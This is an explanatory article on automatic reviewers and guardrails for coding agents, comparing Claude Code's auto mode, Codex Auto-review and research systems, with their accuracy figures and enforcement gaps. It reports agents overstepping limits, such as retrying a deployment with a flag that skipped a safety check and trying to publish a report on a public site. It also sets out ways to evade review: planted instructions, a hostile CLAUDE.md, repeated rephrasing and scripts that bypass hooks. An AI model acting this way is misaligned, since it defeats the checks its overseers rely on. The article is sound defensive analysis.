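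If applied correctly, the rules would have prevented the "Clean up the PR" mistake. But under the March template, a vague request to clean up branches already didn't authorize a mass deletion, and the classifier still misread similar requests. The documented rules describe what Anthropic wants the classifier to do, and only testing can show how often it does so. The 17% miss rate may not hold for the current version, which uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default and, in many sessions, has a server review actions as part of the agent's own model requests.

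One change has loosened the policy. In March, the default rules blocked pushing directly to `main`, usually a project's primary branch, with an exception for the branch the session was working on. The current defaults allow pushes to any branch of the working repository unless its name marks it as a deployment or publication target. The classifier still checks what each push contains. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because pushing the same code could be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

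When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier now also receives `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent. A team can write "never force push" there once, and both the agent and the classifier will read it. However, a project's `CLAUDE.md` often comes with the repository, so the author of a hostile repository could put text in it aimed at the classifier. Anthropic closed a similar route by ignoring classifier settings in a project's settings files, since a repository could otherwise supply its own allow rules. Protection against a hostile `CLAUDE.md` depends on how well the classifier distinguishes the file's contents from the user's own requests.

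### When Codex Auto-review steps in

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review, released in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a replacement for user approval at the sandbox boundary. Some details of the original design may have changed, because a new version followed around the start of August, according to Anthropic. Also in August, OpenAI added a command-line option, `--approve-for-me`, that lets users turn on the reviewer without editing a configuration file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

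The reviewer handles requests that would otherwise wait for a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists these triggers:

- a shell command that asks for more access than the sandbox gives it
- a network request that the sandbox or a policy has blocked
- a file edit outside the folders that the agent may write to
- a call to an app or MCP tool that requires approval
- a visit to a new website in the agent's browser

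Ordinary work inside the sandbox continues without review, but the sandbox can block actions a user might expect it to allow. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox makes a project's `.git` folder read-only. Git stores branches in that folder, so an agent asked to "clean up old branches" would need approval even to delete branches on the user's own machine.

Codex relies partly on the annotations that come with tools from outside servers. It always requires approval for a tool marked as destructive, even if the tool is also marked as read-only.

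### What the Codex reviewer reads

The Codex reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript. The transcript normally includes the user's messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the progress updates the agent has shown the user. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does.

The reviewer also reads the agent's argument for the action. When the Codex agent asks to leave the sandbox, it can attach a written justification. A note on a change to Codex's code, Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, explains that this text stays in the structured record of the action, but that Codex no longer repeats it elsewhere in the reviewer's prompt. ("Guardian" was an early name for the reviewer.)

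| Evidence | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No, apart from notes added by hooks | Relevant ones |
| Agent's explanations | No | Visible updates and the justification |
| Facts about the machine | Git status before some commands | Read-only checks, rarely used |

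The Codex reviewer can better judge the "cancel my job" case. If the query's output shows one job under the user's name, the reviewer can confirm that the agent chose the right one. But the output could also contain planted text, and the agent could present a guess as fact in its justification. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

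It isn't clear which approach is better overall. Leaving out tool results worked better in Anthropic's own test, but that test used one model and a small set of overeager actions. A stronger reviewer might make better use of tool results and be harder to mislead. A fair test would run the same reviewer with and without tool results, and would include tasks where the authorization depends on a tool's output and tasks where that output contains an attack.

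### Weighing risk against authorization

An early version of the Codex reviewer gave each proposed action a single risk score and approved it only if the score was below 80, according to *Add guardian approval MVP*, a note on the code that introduced the reviewer. A single score can't show whether the reviewer considered an action harmless, or dangerous but clearly requested, so a person checking the decision can't tell which part of the judgement went wrong.

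The later policy rates risk and weighs it against the user's authorization:

| Risk | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The action can run if the policy allows it |
| High | The action can run only with enough user authorization and no matching deny rule |
| Critical | The reviewer denies it |

Deleting branches from a shared server can destroy other people's work, so the reviewer might rate it as high risk. A user's instruction to "clean up old branches" only weakly authorizes the deletion, so the reviewer should deny it. The reviewer could allow the same command if the user had listed the branches and asked the agent to delete them from the server.

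Codex can display both assessments alongside the verdict, which should make errors easier to diagnose. A high risk rating with a generous reading of consent, for example, would be the same mistake Anthropic found in most of its misses. But the reviewer can still misread consent, because it has to decide whether the user's words cover everything the command affects.

A critical risk rating, like a hard denial in Claude Code, limits what the user can authorize through conversation. If a user manually approves a retry of a denied action, the Codex reviewer treats the approval as evidence and can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This protects against careless approvals and against attackers who make planted text look like the user's consent.

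### Why the acting agent doesn't review itself

Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer decides only whether one proposed action should run. Keeping that decision in a separate model call also lets OpenAI test and improve the approval policy without changing the agent.

This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that Gemma preferred prohibited actions even though it had judged them correctly. A separate reviewer can act on such a judgement when the working agent would not.

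The reviewer and the agent have separate roles but can run on the same model. OpenAI's reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 at its release, and the early version fell back to the agent's own model if GPT-5.4 was unavailable. Two copies of a model may make the same mistakes. If a model tends to assume that a database called `staging` is safe to erase, a second copy may accept that assumption, especially after reading the first copy's explanation. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful reviewers were better at recognising both risk and the user's intent, so using a weaker model just to make the reviewer independent could also reduce safety.

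A separate reviewer also offers limited protection against an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look benign, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. Auto mode's classifier does not see the agent's explanations, but an agent could still disguise a harmful plan as a series of ordinary commands.

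## How accurate automatic reviewers are, and how they compare with human approval

An automatic reviewer that misses some dangerous commands can still improve safety if the person it replaces would have approved more of them. This comparison affects many people because interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the reviewers. Independent researchers have run a few tests and found much worse performance.

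### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, but it doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all prompts.

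Users seem to pay more attention to broader questions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may prefer another approach.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the checks off, and for these users an automatic reviewer replaces very little human review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules let any Python or Node program run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among Codex users at OpenAI, including one person who had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its approvals and sandbox turned off.

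### A test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic's best evidence about human reviewers comes from an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

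The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of the two blocked the command, and the rest of this table follows from those counts:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

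Auto mode caught 800 commands that the testers missed, while the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. Requiring both to approve would have added little, raising the total caught from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue probably explains some of this decline, although people who got through that many prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, showing people fewer prompts might help less than the idea of approval fatigue suggests.

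The test environment makes it hard to know how people would behave at work. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic, which designed the study and published the results, also had an interest in the outcome.

The commands may also have been unusually easy for auto mode to catch. They were clearly dangerous, and since the researchers inserted them, the testers had presumably never asked for anything like them. Auto mode was therefore unlikely to make its most common known mistake, misreading a vague request as consent. Its 83% catch rate on real overeager actions may better predict how it performs in ordinary work. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% in the study, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or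 auto mode blocked harmless commands.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. It had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

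Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages describe only flagged sessions, and the pipeline may not flag the same share of sessions in each mode. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would appear in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. If the pipeline instead flagged fewer auto mode sessions than manual ones, comparing the percentages would understate auto mode's advantage.

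Blocking commands could itself lower auto mode's percentage. If the classifier blocks a dangerous command and the pipeline flags the attempt, the session counts as flagged even though no harm occurred. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag or how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic could remove both problems by assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of all sessions, but serious harm is probably so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

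### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and where data was going. Apollo then tested the new version, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across both groups of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

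On the attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12 of every 100 attacks, the new one would catch 6 of those and miss about 2 others, leaving about 8 misses. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the changes also caused more harmless actions to be blocked, and it warns that the 7% isn't an estimate for real traffic.

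These figures come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no figures, but it describes some difficulties in deciding what counts as a miss. A reviewer can block a risky change when the agent first writes it, or wait until the agent tries to run or publish it. Blocking early interrupts work that might never cause harm, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

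Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well Claude Code and Codex resist planted instructions. The company used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Agent | Without approval checks | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.205 (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0.09% on average | 0% |
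| Codex 0.144.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code did better, but the test provides little evidence about auto mode's effectiveness. Even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review reduced the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42. The test measured each company's model and reviewer together, and most of the difference between the companies' results comes from the models.

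The setup also limits the comparison. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and it used its own browser tools, so it didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI has since updated both Auto-review and the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with the newer model. OpenAI ran that test itself, without Auto-review, but the result suggests that the gap is now smaller.

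The 720 failed attempts also don't rule out a successful attack, because they covered only 72 scenarios. If these were a random sample of possible attacks, up to about 4% of such attacks could still work. Real attackers can also keep adapting until an attack succeeds. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 a researcher named Rehberger got attacks past Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the setup. Rehberger noted that these samples were small. Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, accepted in August that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

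### Auto-review's scores

Trębacz and colleagues published these results for Auto-review in April 2026:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt-injection attacks denied, three serious types | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt-injection attacks denied, all types | 90.2% |
| Harmful runs in MonitoringBench (hard version) with at least one action denied | 96.1% |
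| Real requests to leave the sandbox approved | 99.1% |

The overeager actions included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Auto-review's 90.3% is hard to compare with auto mode's 83% because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones that someone had noticed. The two companies may also have defined overeager behaviour differently.

Where that line falls can change a score considerably. The prompt-injection result drops from 99.3% to 90.2% when the test includes attacks that delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it considered them too minor to block, and that they often agreed with it. The MonitoringBench score can also overstate how well the reviewer prevents harm, because a run counts as caught even if the reviewer denies only a harmless step or acts after the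 damage is done.

Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate comes from requests that OpenAI's employees had already approved. Some of the other 0.9% may be correct denials rather than false positives, because people approve dangerous commands too. The figure also covers only requests that reach the reviewer. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox without review, and Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720. After the 7 denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue in 4 cases and asks the user in 3.

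These scores may not describe the reviewer people use now. They come from GPT-5.4, which, according to OpenAI's release notes, was due to be removed from Codex on August 31 for anyone signed in with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a newer test of what an agent does after a denial. Each task started just after Auto-review had refused a request, and the model failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a loophole to avoid review. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. This is encouraging, because a denial achieves little if the agent finds another way to cause the same harm, but the test doesn't measure whether Auto-review denies the right requests.

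### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Auto mode did far worse on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 128 prompts for routine server and deployment work. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left out which items the agent should change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the change was. The researchers then judged each of the 253 changes the agent tried to make.

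Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, partly because it lets agents edit files inside the project without running the classifier on the edits. These edits made up 36.8% of all changes. When a command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so on these requests a block was almost no evidence of whether the action was authorized.

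Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because their prompts were deliberately ambiguous and ordinary requests are often clearer. But users who often give agents vague instructions should expect a higher miss rate than Anthropic's. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information and stricter rules on consent.

More recently, Wu, Chen and colleagues tested auto mode while developing a competing system (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026). They used 682 software tasks from the SABER benchmark, in which the obvious way to complete a reasonable request can cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% when the same agent model ran without approval. On 102 other tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode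 and in 71.6% without approval.

Auto mode's small effect on the second set makes sense, because the user had requested the command and the harm was in code that the command's text didn't show. But Wu and colleagues ran the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash and replaced the classifier's usual model with GPT-5.6 Luna, so they didn't test the product that Anthropic ships. The runs without approval also used a different harness, which may account for some of the difference.

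### What the error rates mean in ordinary work

Anthropic's error rates from March, 83% recall and 0.4% false positives, give a rough idea of how many mistakes a user can expect. Suppose that one reviewed call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless:

`caught: 100 × 0.83 = 83`

`missed: 100 − 83 = 17`

`false blocks: 99,900 × 0.004 ≈ 400`

`share of blocks that are correct: 83 / (83 + 400) ≈ 17%`

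About five of every six blocks would be mistakes, even though the classifier allows 99.6% of harmless calls. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of danger:

| Dangerous calls | Caught per 100,000 calls | Missed | False blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 8 | about 2 | 400 | 2% |

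The number of false blocks barely changes, so a record of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm the classifier has prevented. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions include a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But false blocks alone could produce that figure, because at a 0.4% false-positive rate, a session with 26 harmless reviewed calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

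Most false blocks here only make the agent retry, so a low share of correct blocks is a less serious problem than it would be if a person had to investigate each one. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex recovered without help after more than half of its denials. Four hundred retries may be acceptable to stop 83 dangerous actions, especially if some of them would have destroyed data.

The 17 misses are much less certain than the 400 false blocks, because the miss rate comes from only 52 actions. Its plausible range of about 9% to 30% is a Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, with `p` = 9/52, `n` = 52 and `z` = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

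`(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

In the example above, auto mode could therefore miss 9 to 30 of the 100 dangerous calls. Anthropic would need roughly 200 real cases to halve the width of this range. The range also doesn't account for differences between Anthropic's cases and another user's work, which Ji and colleagues' results suggest can matter much more.

### When a person should still decide

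Automatic review is easiest to justify for routine work, because nobody is likely to read every call in a long session carefully. In the tester study, human reviewers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. Even if people are several times more careful with their own files, auto mode would probably still catch more. It also gives people less reason to turn off approval checks altogether.

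High-stakes changes are different because they are few and a mistake can do serious damage. Suppose a team's agent makes 2,000 calls a day, five of which change a production database. An engineer can't study all 2,000 but can spend ten minutes on each of the five. The engineer may also know things that aren't in the conversation, such as that last night's backup failed or that another team still uses a table. None of these studies measured this kind of review, so the testers' 13.6% is not a fair estimate of what a careful engineer would catch.

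But a prompt alone may not lead to careful review of those five changes. The testers approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, when they had answered few prompts. An engineer would probably do better with enough time to check and a description of what will change, how to reverse it and which systems depend on it. The automatic reviewer can still check the command, since it may notice something the engineer misses.

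Both companies warn against relying completely on their reviewers. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it said switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees in future.

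Even at the 89% catch rate from the tester study, about one dangerous command in nine would run. Willison recommends keeping agents away from data and tools that could do serious harm. For example, an agent without a password for the production database can't delete its contents, even if the reviewer approves the command.

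## Turning a verdict into an enforced block

An accurate verdict prevents harm only if the harness requests it before the call runs and then applies it. Enforcement can fail if the call never reaches the reviewer, the check crashes, or the agent responds to a block by doing the same thing another way.

### One call through a hook

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* follows a single call, `rm -rf /tmp/build`, through a PreToolUse hook in Claude Code:

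1. **Interception.** The harness holds the call and fires the PreToolUse event.
2. **Lookup.** It finds the hooks registered for the shell tool. This one has an extra condition, `Bash(rm *)`, so it runs only for `rm` commands.
3. **Verdict.** The harness passes the tool's name and arguments to a short script, which searches the command for the text `rm -rf` and returns "deny" with a reason.
4. **Denial.** The harness drops the call and gives the agent the reason.

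If the script doesn't find the text, it exits without output and the ordinary permission rules apply to the call. The example script doesn't log its decision, though it could be changed to do so.

The enforcement works, but the rule is weak. The script would miss `rm -fr /tmp/build`, which does exactly the same thing.

Hooks also run when a subagent calls a tool, so an agent can't avoid them by delegating. An organisation can install managed hooks, which user or project settings can't remove or disable.

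### Aegis, a firewall for tool calls

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a similar checkpoint that works with 14 agent frameworks. One line of code patches the software library through which the agent contacts its model. When the model returns a tool call, the patched library holds the call and sends it to a separate service:

1. **Extraction.** Aegis collects every piece of text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting.
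2. **Scan.** It compares the text with 22 patterns for threats such as SQL injection (hostile commands hidden in a database query) and access to password files.
3. **Policy.** It checks the call against the organisation's rules.
4. **Decision.** It allows low-risk and medium-risk calls, blocks policy violations and holds high-risk calls for a person.
5. **Log.** It signs a record of the decision and links it to the previous one.

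The link is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the new record and the previous hash:

`hash(n) = SHA-256(record(n) + hash(n − 1))`

If someone later edits a record, its hash no longer matches, and an auditor can detect the change.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, negligible next to the second or more that a model usually takes to respond.

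The 48 attacks show that the pipeline works on known techniques, but they say little about new ones. Yuan and colleagues chose them from published attack methods, the same kind of material that a pattern author would use. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, a true miss rate of up to about 6% would be consistent with no misses:

`1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06`

The false-positive rate is also uncertain. All six false positives were database queries containing OR, so an agent that writes many such queries would have more calls wrongly flagged. The harmless calls were mainly queries, file reads, web requests and text processing. Coding agents often chain shell commands and download files, and Aegis has patterns for shell operators and downloads, so its false-positive rate could be much higher for them.

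Aegis doesn't protect against calls that bypass the patched library. For example, if an agent runs a script that opens its own database connection, Aegis can check the command that starts the script but not the queries the script sends.

### Which calls reach the reviewer

A reviewer can stop only the calls it receives:

`share of dangerous calls stopped = share reviewed × recall`

A reviewer with 90% recall that receives half of the dangerous calls will stop only 45% of them. Anthropic divides calls in auto mode into three tiers, and only the last goes to the classifier:

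| Tier | Calls | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Built-in tools that can't change anything, and calls that match the user's allow rules | Run without review |
| 2 | File edits inside the project | Run without review |
| 3 | Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, outside tools and new subagents | Go to the classifier |

Deny rules and explicit ask rules apply before the classifier, so it can't approve a call that a deny rule forbids.

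Anthropic leaves project edits unreviewed because the user can inspect them through version control. This saves time, but it is one reason Ji and colleagues found such a high miss rate.

Allow rules could leave a much larger gap, because 49.5% of active command-line users had one for shell commands in June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

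Auto mode ignores rules that it recognises as allowing arbitrary code, because an agent could otherwise skip the classifier by putting any action in a Python script. These rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic admits that its list of overly broad rules is incomplete, so rules missing from the list may still let commands through unreviewed.

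In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewer received 720 and denied 7. The other 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review.

The 7 denials therefore don't measure harm among the 9,280 unreviewed actions, where the sandbox was the main protection. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous and 4 of those destroyed work inside the project folder. A reviewer with 90% recall would check only the other 6 and stop about 5 of them, or about half of all the dangerous actions.

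If too many routine actions need approval, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox, for example by making one more folder writable, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. It also recommends narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, because a rule for all of `python` can remove the boundary that the reviewer is supposed to guard.

### When the check fails

When a check crashes, times out or returns an answer that the harness can't read, a system that fails closed denies the action, while one that fails open lets it run.

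Command hooks in Claude Code usually fail open by default, meaning the action goes ahead if the hook fails. A hook can block an action by exiting with code 2, but Claude Code treats most other error codes as non-blocking. The Prompt Shelf warns that these include code 1, the usual Unix code for failure. A Python hook normally exits with code 1 when it crashes, so a bug in a security check could let through the command it was written to stop. Recent versions have an `onFailure` setting that makes a failed hook block the action.

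Auto mode is stricter. Its documented denials include cases where the classifier produced no verdict.

Failing open is especially risky if an attacker can make the check fail. Yuan and colleagues tested this by hiding attacks deep inside a call's arguments. Aegis found the attacks nested 9 and 20 levels deep. An attack at 50 levels was deeper than Aegis could read, so it flagged the call as suspicious.

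When a guardrail fails closed, an outage can halt harmless work, and the agent may wrongly conclude that its plan was dangerous. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe.

### Hard denials and repeated attempts

Some blocks apply no matter what the user says in the conversation. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission prompts. In auto mode, a user's request also can't override the hard denial on sending private data externally, but the user can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Hard denials therefore protect against an agent misunderstanding a request or a classifier wrongly detecting consent, but they don't stop a determined user.

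Harnesses also need to limit repeated attempts, because an agent that keeps rephrasing a forbidden action may eventually get it approved. If a reviewer misses each attempt with probability `m`, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of `k` attempts succeeds is:

`1 − (1 − m)^k`

With auto mode's 17% miss rate from March, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty. These figures are probably too high because real attempts aren't independent, and a classifier that blocks one version will probably block a similar one. But the risk still grows with each attempt, so a harness shouldn't let an agent try indefinitely.

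Codex ends the turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews, which is similar to auto mode's limit of 3 in a row or 20 in total. The 50-review window catches an agent that mixes blocked requests with harmless ones, because any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count.

The March version of auto mode ended the process when it reached its limit in an unattended run, because nobody was there to take over. Unattended runs also deny any call that would still need a prompt.

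For automated jobs, developers can use the `dontAsk` mode, which runs only tools and commands they have approved in advance. Anthropic gives the example of a job that may read files and run `npm test`. The mode is predictable, but a job can fail if it needs a command that nobody approved.

### Feedback after a block

After a block, the agent can try a safer approach, ask the user, stop, or look for a way around the block. In one incident at Anthropic, a deployment failed a safety check, and the agent retried it with a flag that skipped the check. In another, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt and asked the user what to do.

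Both companies try to steer agents away from workarounds. Codex returns the reviewer's reason to the agent, with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative"; otherwise it has to stop and ask.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (June 2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied how much this feedback helps. They first tested existing guardrails against planted instructions. The guardrails detected 59% of the attacks on average, but fewer than 38% of the detected attacks failed. Many attacks also succeeded when the guardrails' output was added to the agent's context, which suggests that advisory verdicts aren't enough.

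Sun and colleagues then built TRIAD, in which a guard model with 9 billion parameters checks each proposed call and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Proceed:** the call runs.
- **Refuse:** the agent declines the task without running the call.
- **Update:** the agent receives an explanation of the problem and proposes a new call, which the guard checks again.

The guard allows up to three rounds of revision. If it hasn't approved a call by then, the run ends without executing one. 93% of updates led to a "proceed" or "refuse" verdict after one revision.

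The researchers combined 51 ordinary tasks with 40 malicious instructions, placed in either the user's message or a tool's output. Across four agent models, TRIAD reduced the average attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42%. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed despite the attack rose from 28.45% to 68.60%.

The next table compares TRIAD's own guard with TS-Guard, which the researchers placed in the same loop. It covers attacks hidden in tool output, on two of the four models:

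| Agent | Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | TS-Guard | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | TRIAD's guard | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 27.4% | 70.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | TS-Guard | 3.5% | 52.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | TRIAD's guard | 11.4% | 72.8% | 4.3% |

With Qwen, the new guard was clearly better than TS-Guard because it stopped nearly as many attacks and let the agent finish most tasks. With GPT-5.1, it let through about three times as many attacks as TS-Guard, but the agent completed 20 percentage points more tasks. That might be a bad trade where one successful attack could leak a company's data.

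The attacks used simple wording such as "Ignore previous instructions", and current models may resist them better. The loop adds a model call before every action, and more calls when the agent must revise its plan.

### Working inside a sandbox

A sandbox usually gives the agent much less feedback. When the operating system blocks an operation, the agent receives an ordinary error that doesn't explain the policy.

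Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how this affects coding agents. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with three runs per task at each of three policy levels:

- **Control:** the agent has full administrator rights and unrestricted network access.
- **Non-root:** the agent works from an ordinary account.
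- **Strict:** the agent also has a list of permitted websites, can write to only a few folders and can't gain extra privileges.

The strict policy sends network traffic through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure. Every program the agent starts inherits the same restrictions, so the agent can't escape them by putting a forbidden action in a script, as it sometimes can with a harness that checks only tool calls.

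The setup also fails closed. Before each run, automatic probes try forbidden operations and ways around the restrictions, and check that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard that attempt and start again in a new sandbox.

All 12 agents completed fewer tasks under the strict policy and cost more to run, but the size of each effect varied widely:

| Model | Change in success rate | Change in cost per task |
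|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Seven tasks were impossible under the strict policy. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% of runs and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%, but the agents still rarely gave up early.

Some of the extra cost came from workarounds. The researchers read 200 runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks and found that it usually rebuilt blocked tools from source or found substitute data. Its median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Agents also kept trying when they couldn't reach a website. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 such denials, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit a block on administrator rights.

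A clear explanation might have saved some of these attempts, but the study didn't test that. It also didn't measure how much harm the policies prevented.

Whether a workaround is acceptable depends on the purpose of the restriction. If the usual download site for a package is blocked, an agent may get the same package from a permitted site. That workaround is fine if the policy is meant to keep the agent away from unknown servers, but not if it is meant to stop the agent from installing software. The agent can't tell from a bare network error which purpose applies, but a reviewer can include the purpose in an explanation.

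### Rule languages and model verdicts

Organisations can also write their restrictions in a language designed for agents. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, developed one in which each rule has a trigger, optional conditions and a response. Their example asks the user to approve a bank transfer unless the recipient is a family member:

`rule @inspect_transfer`
`trigger Transfer`
`check !is_to_family_member`
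`enforce user_inspection`
`end`

The exclamation mark means "not". Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a predefined action or tell the agent's model to reconsider.

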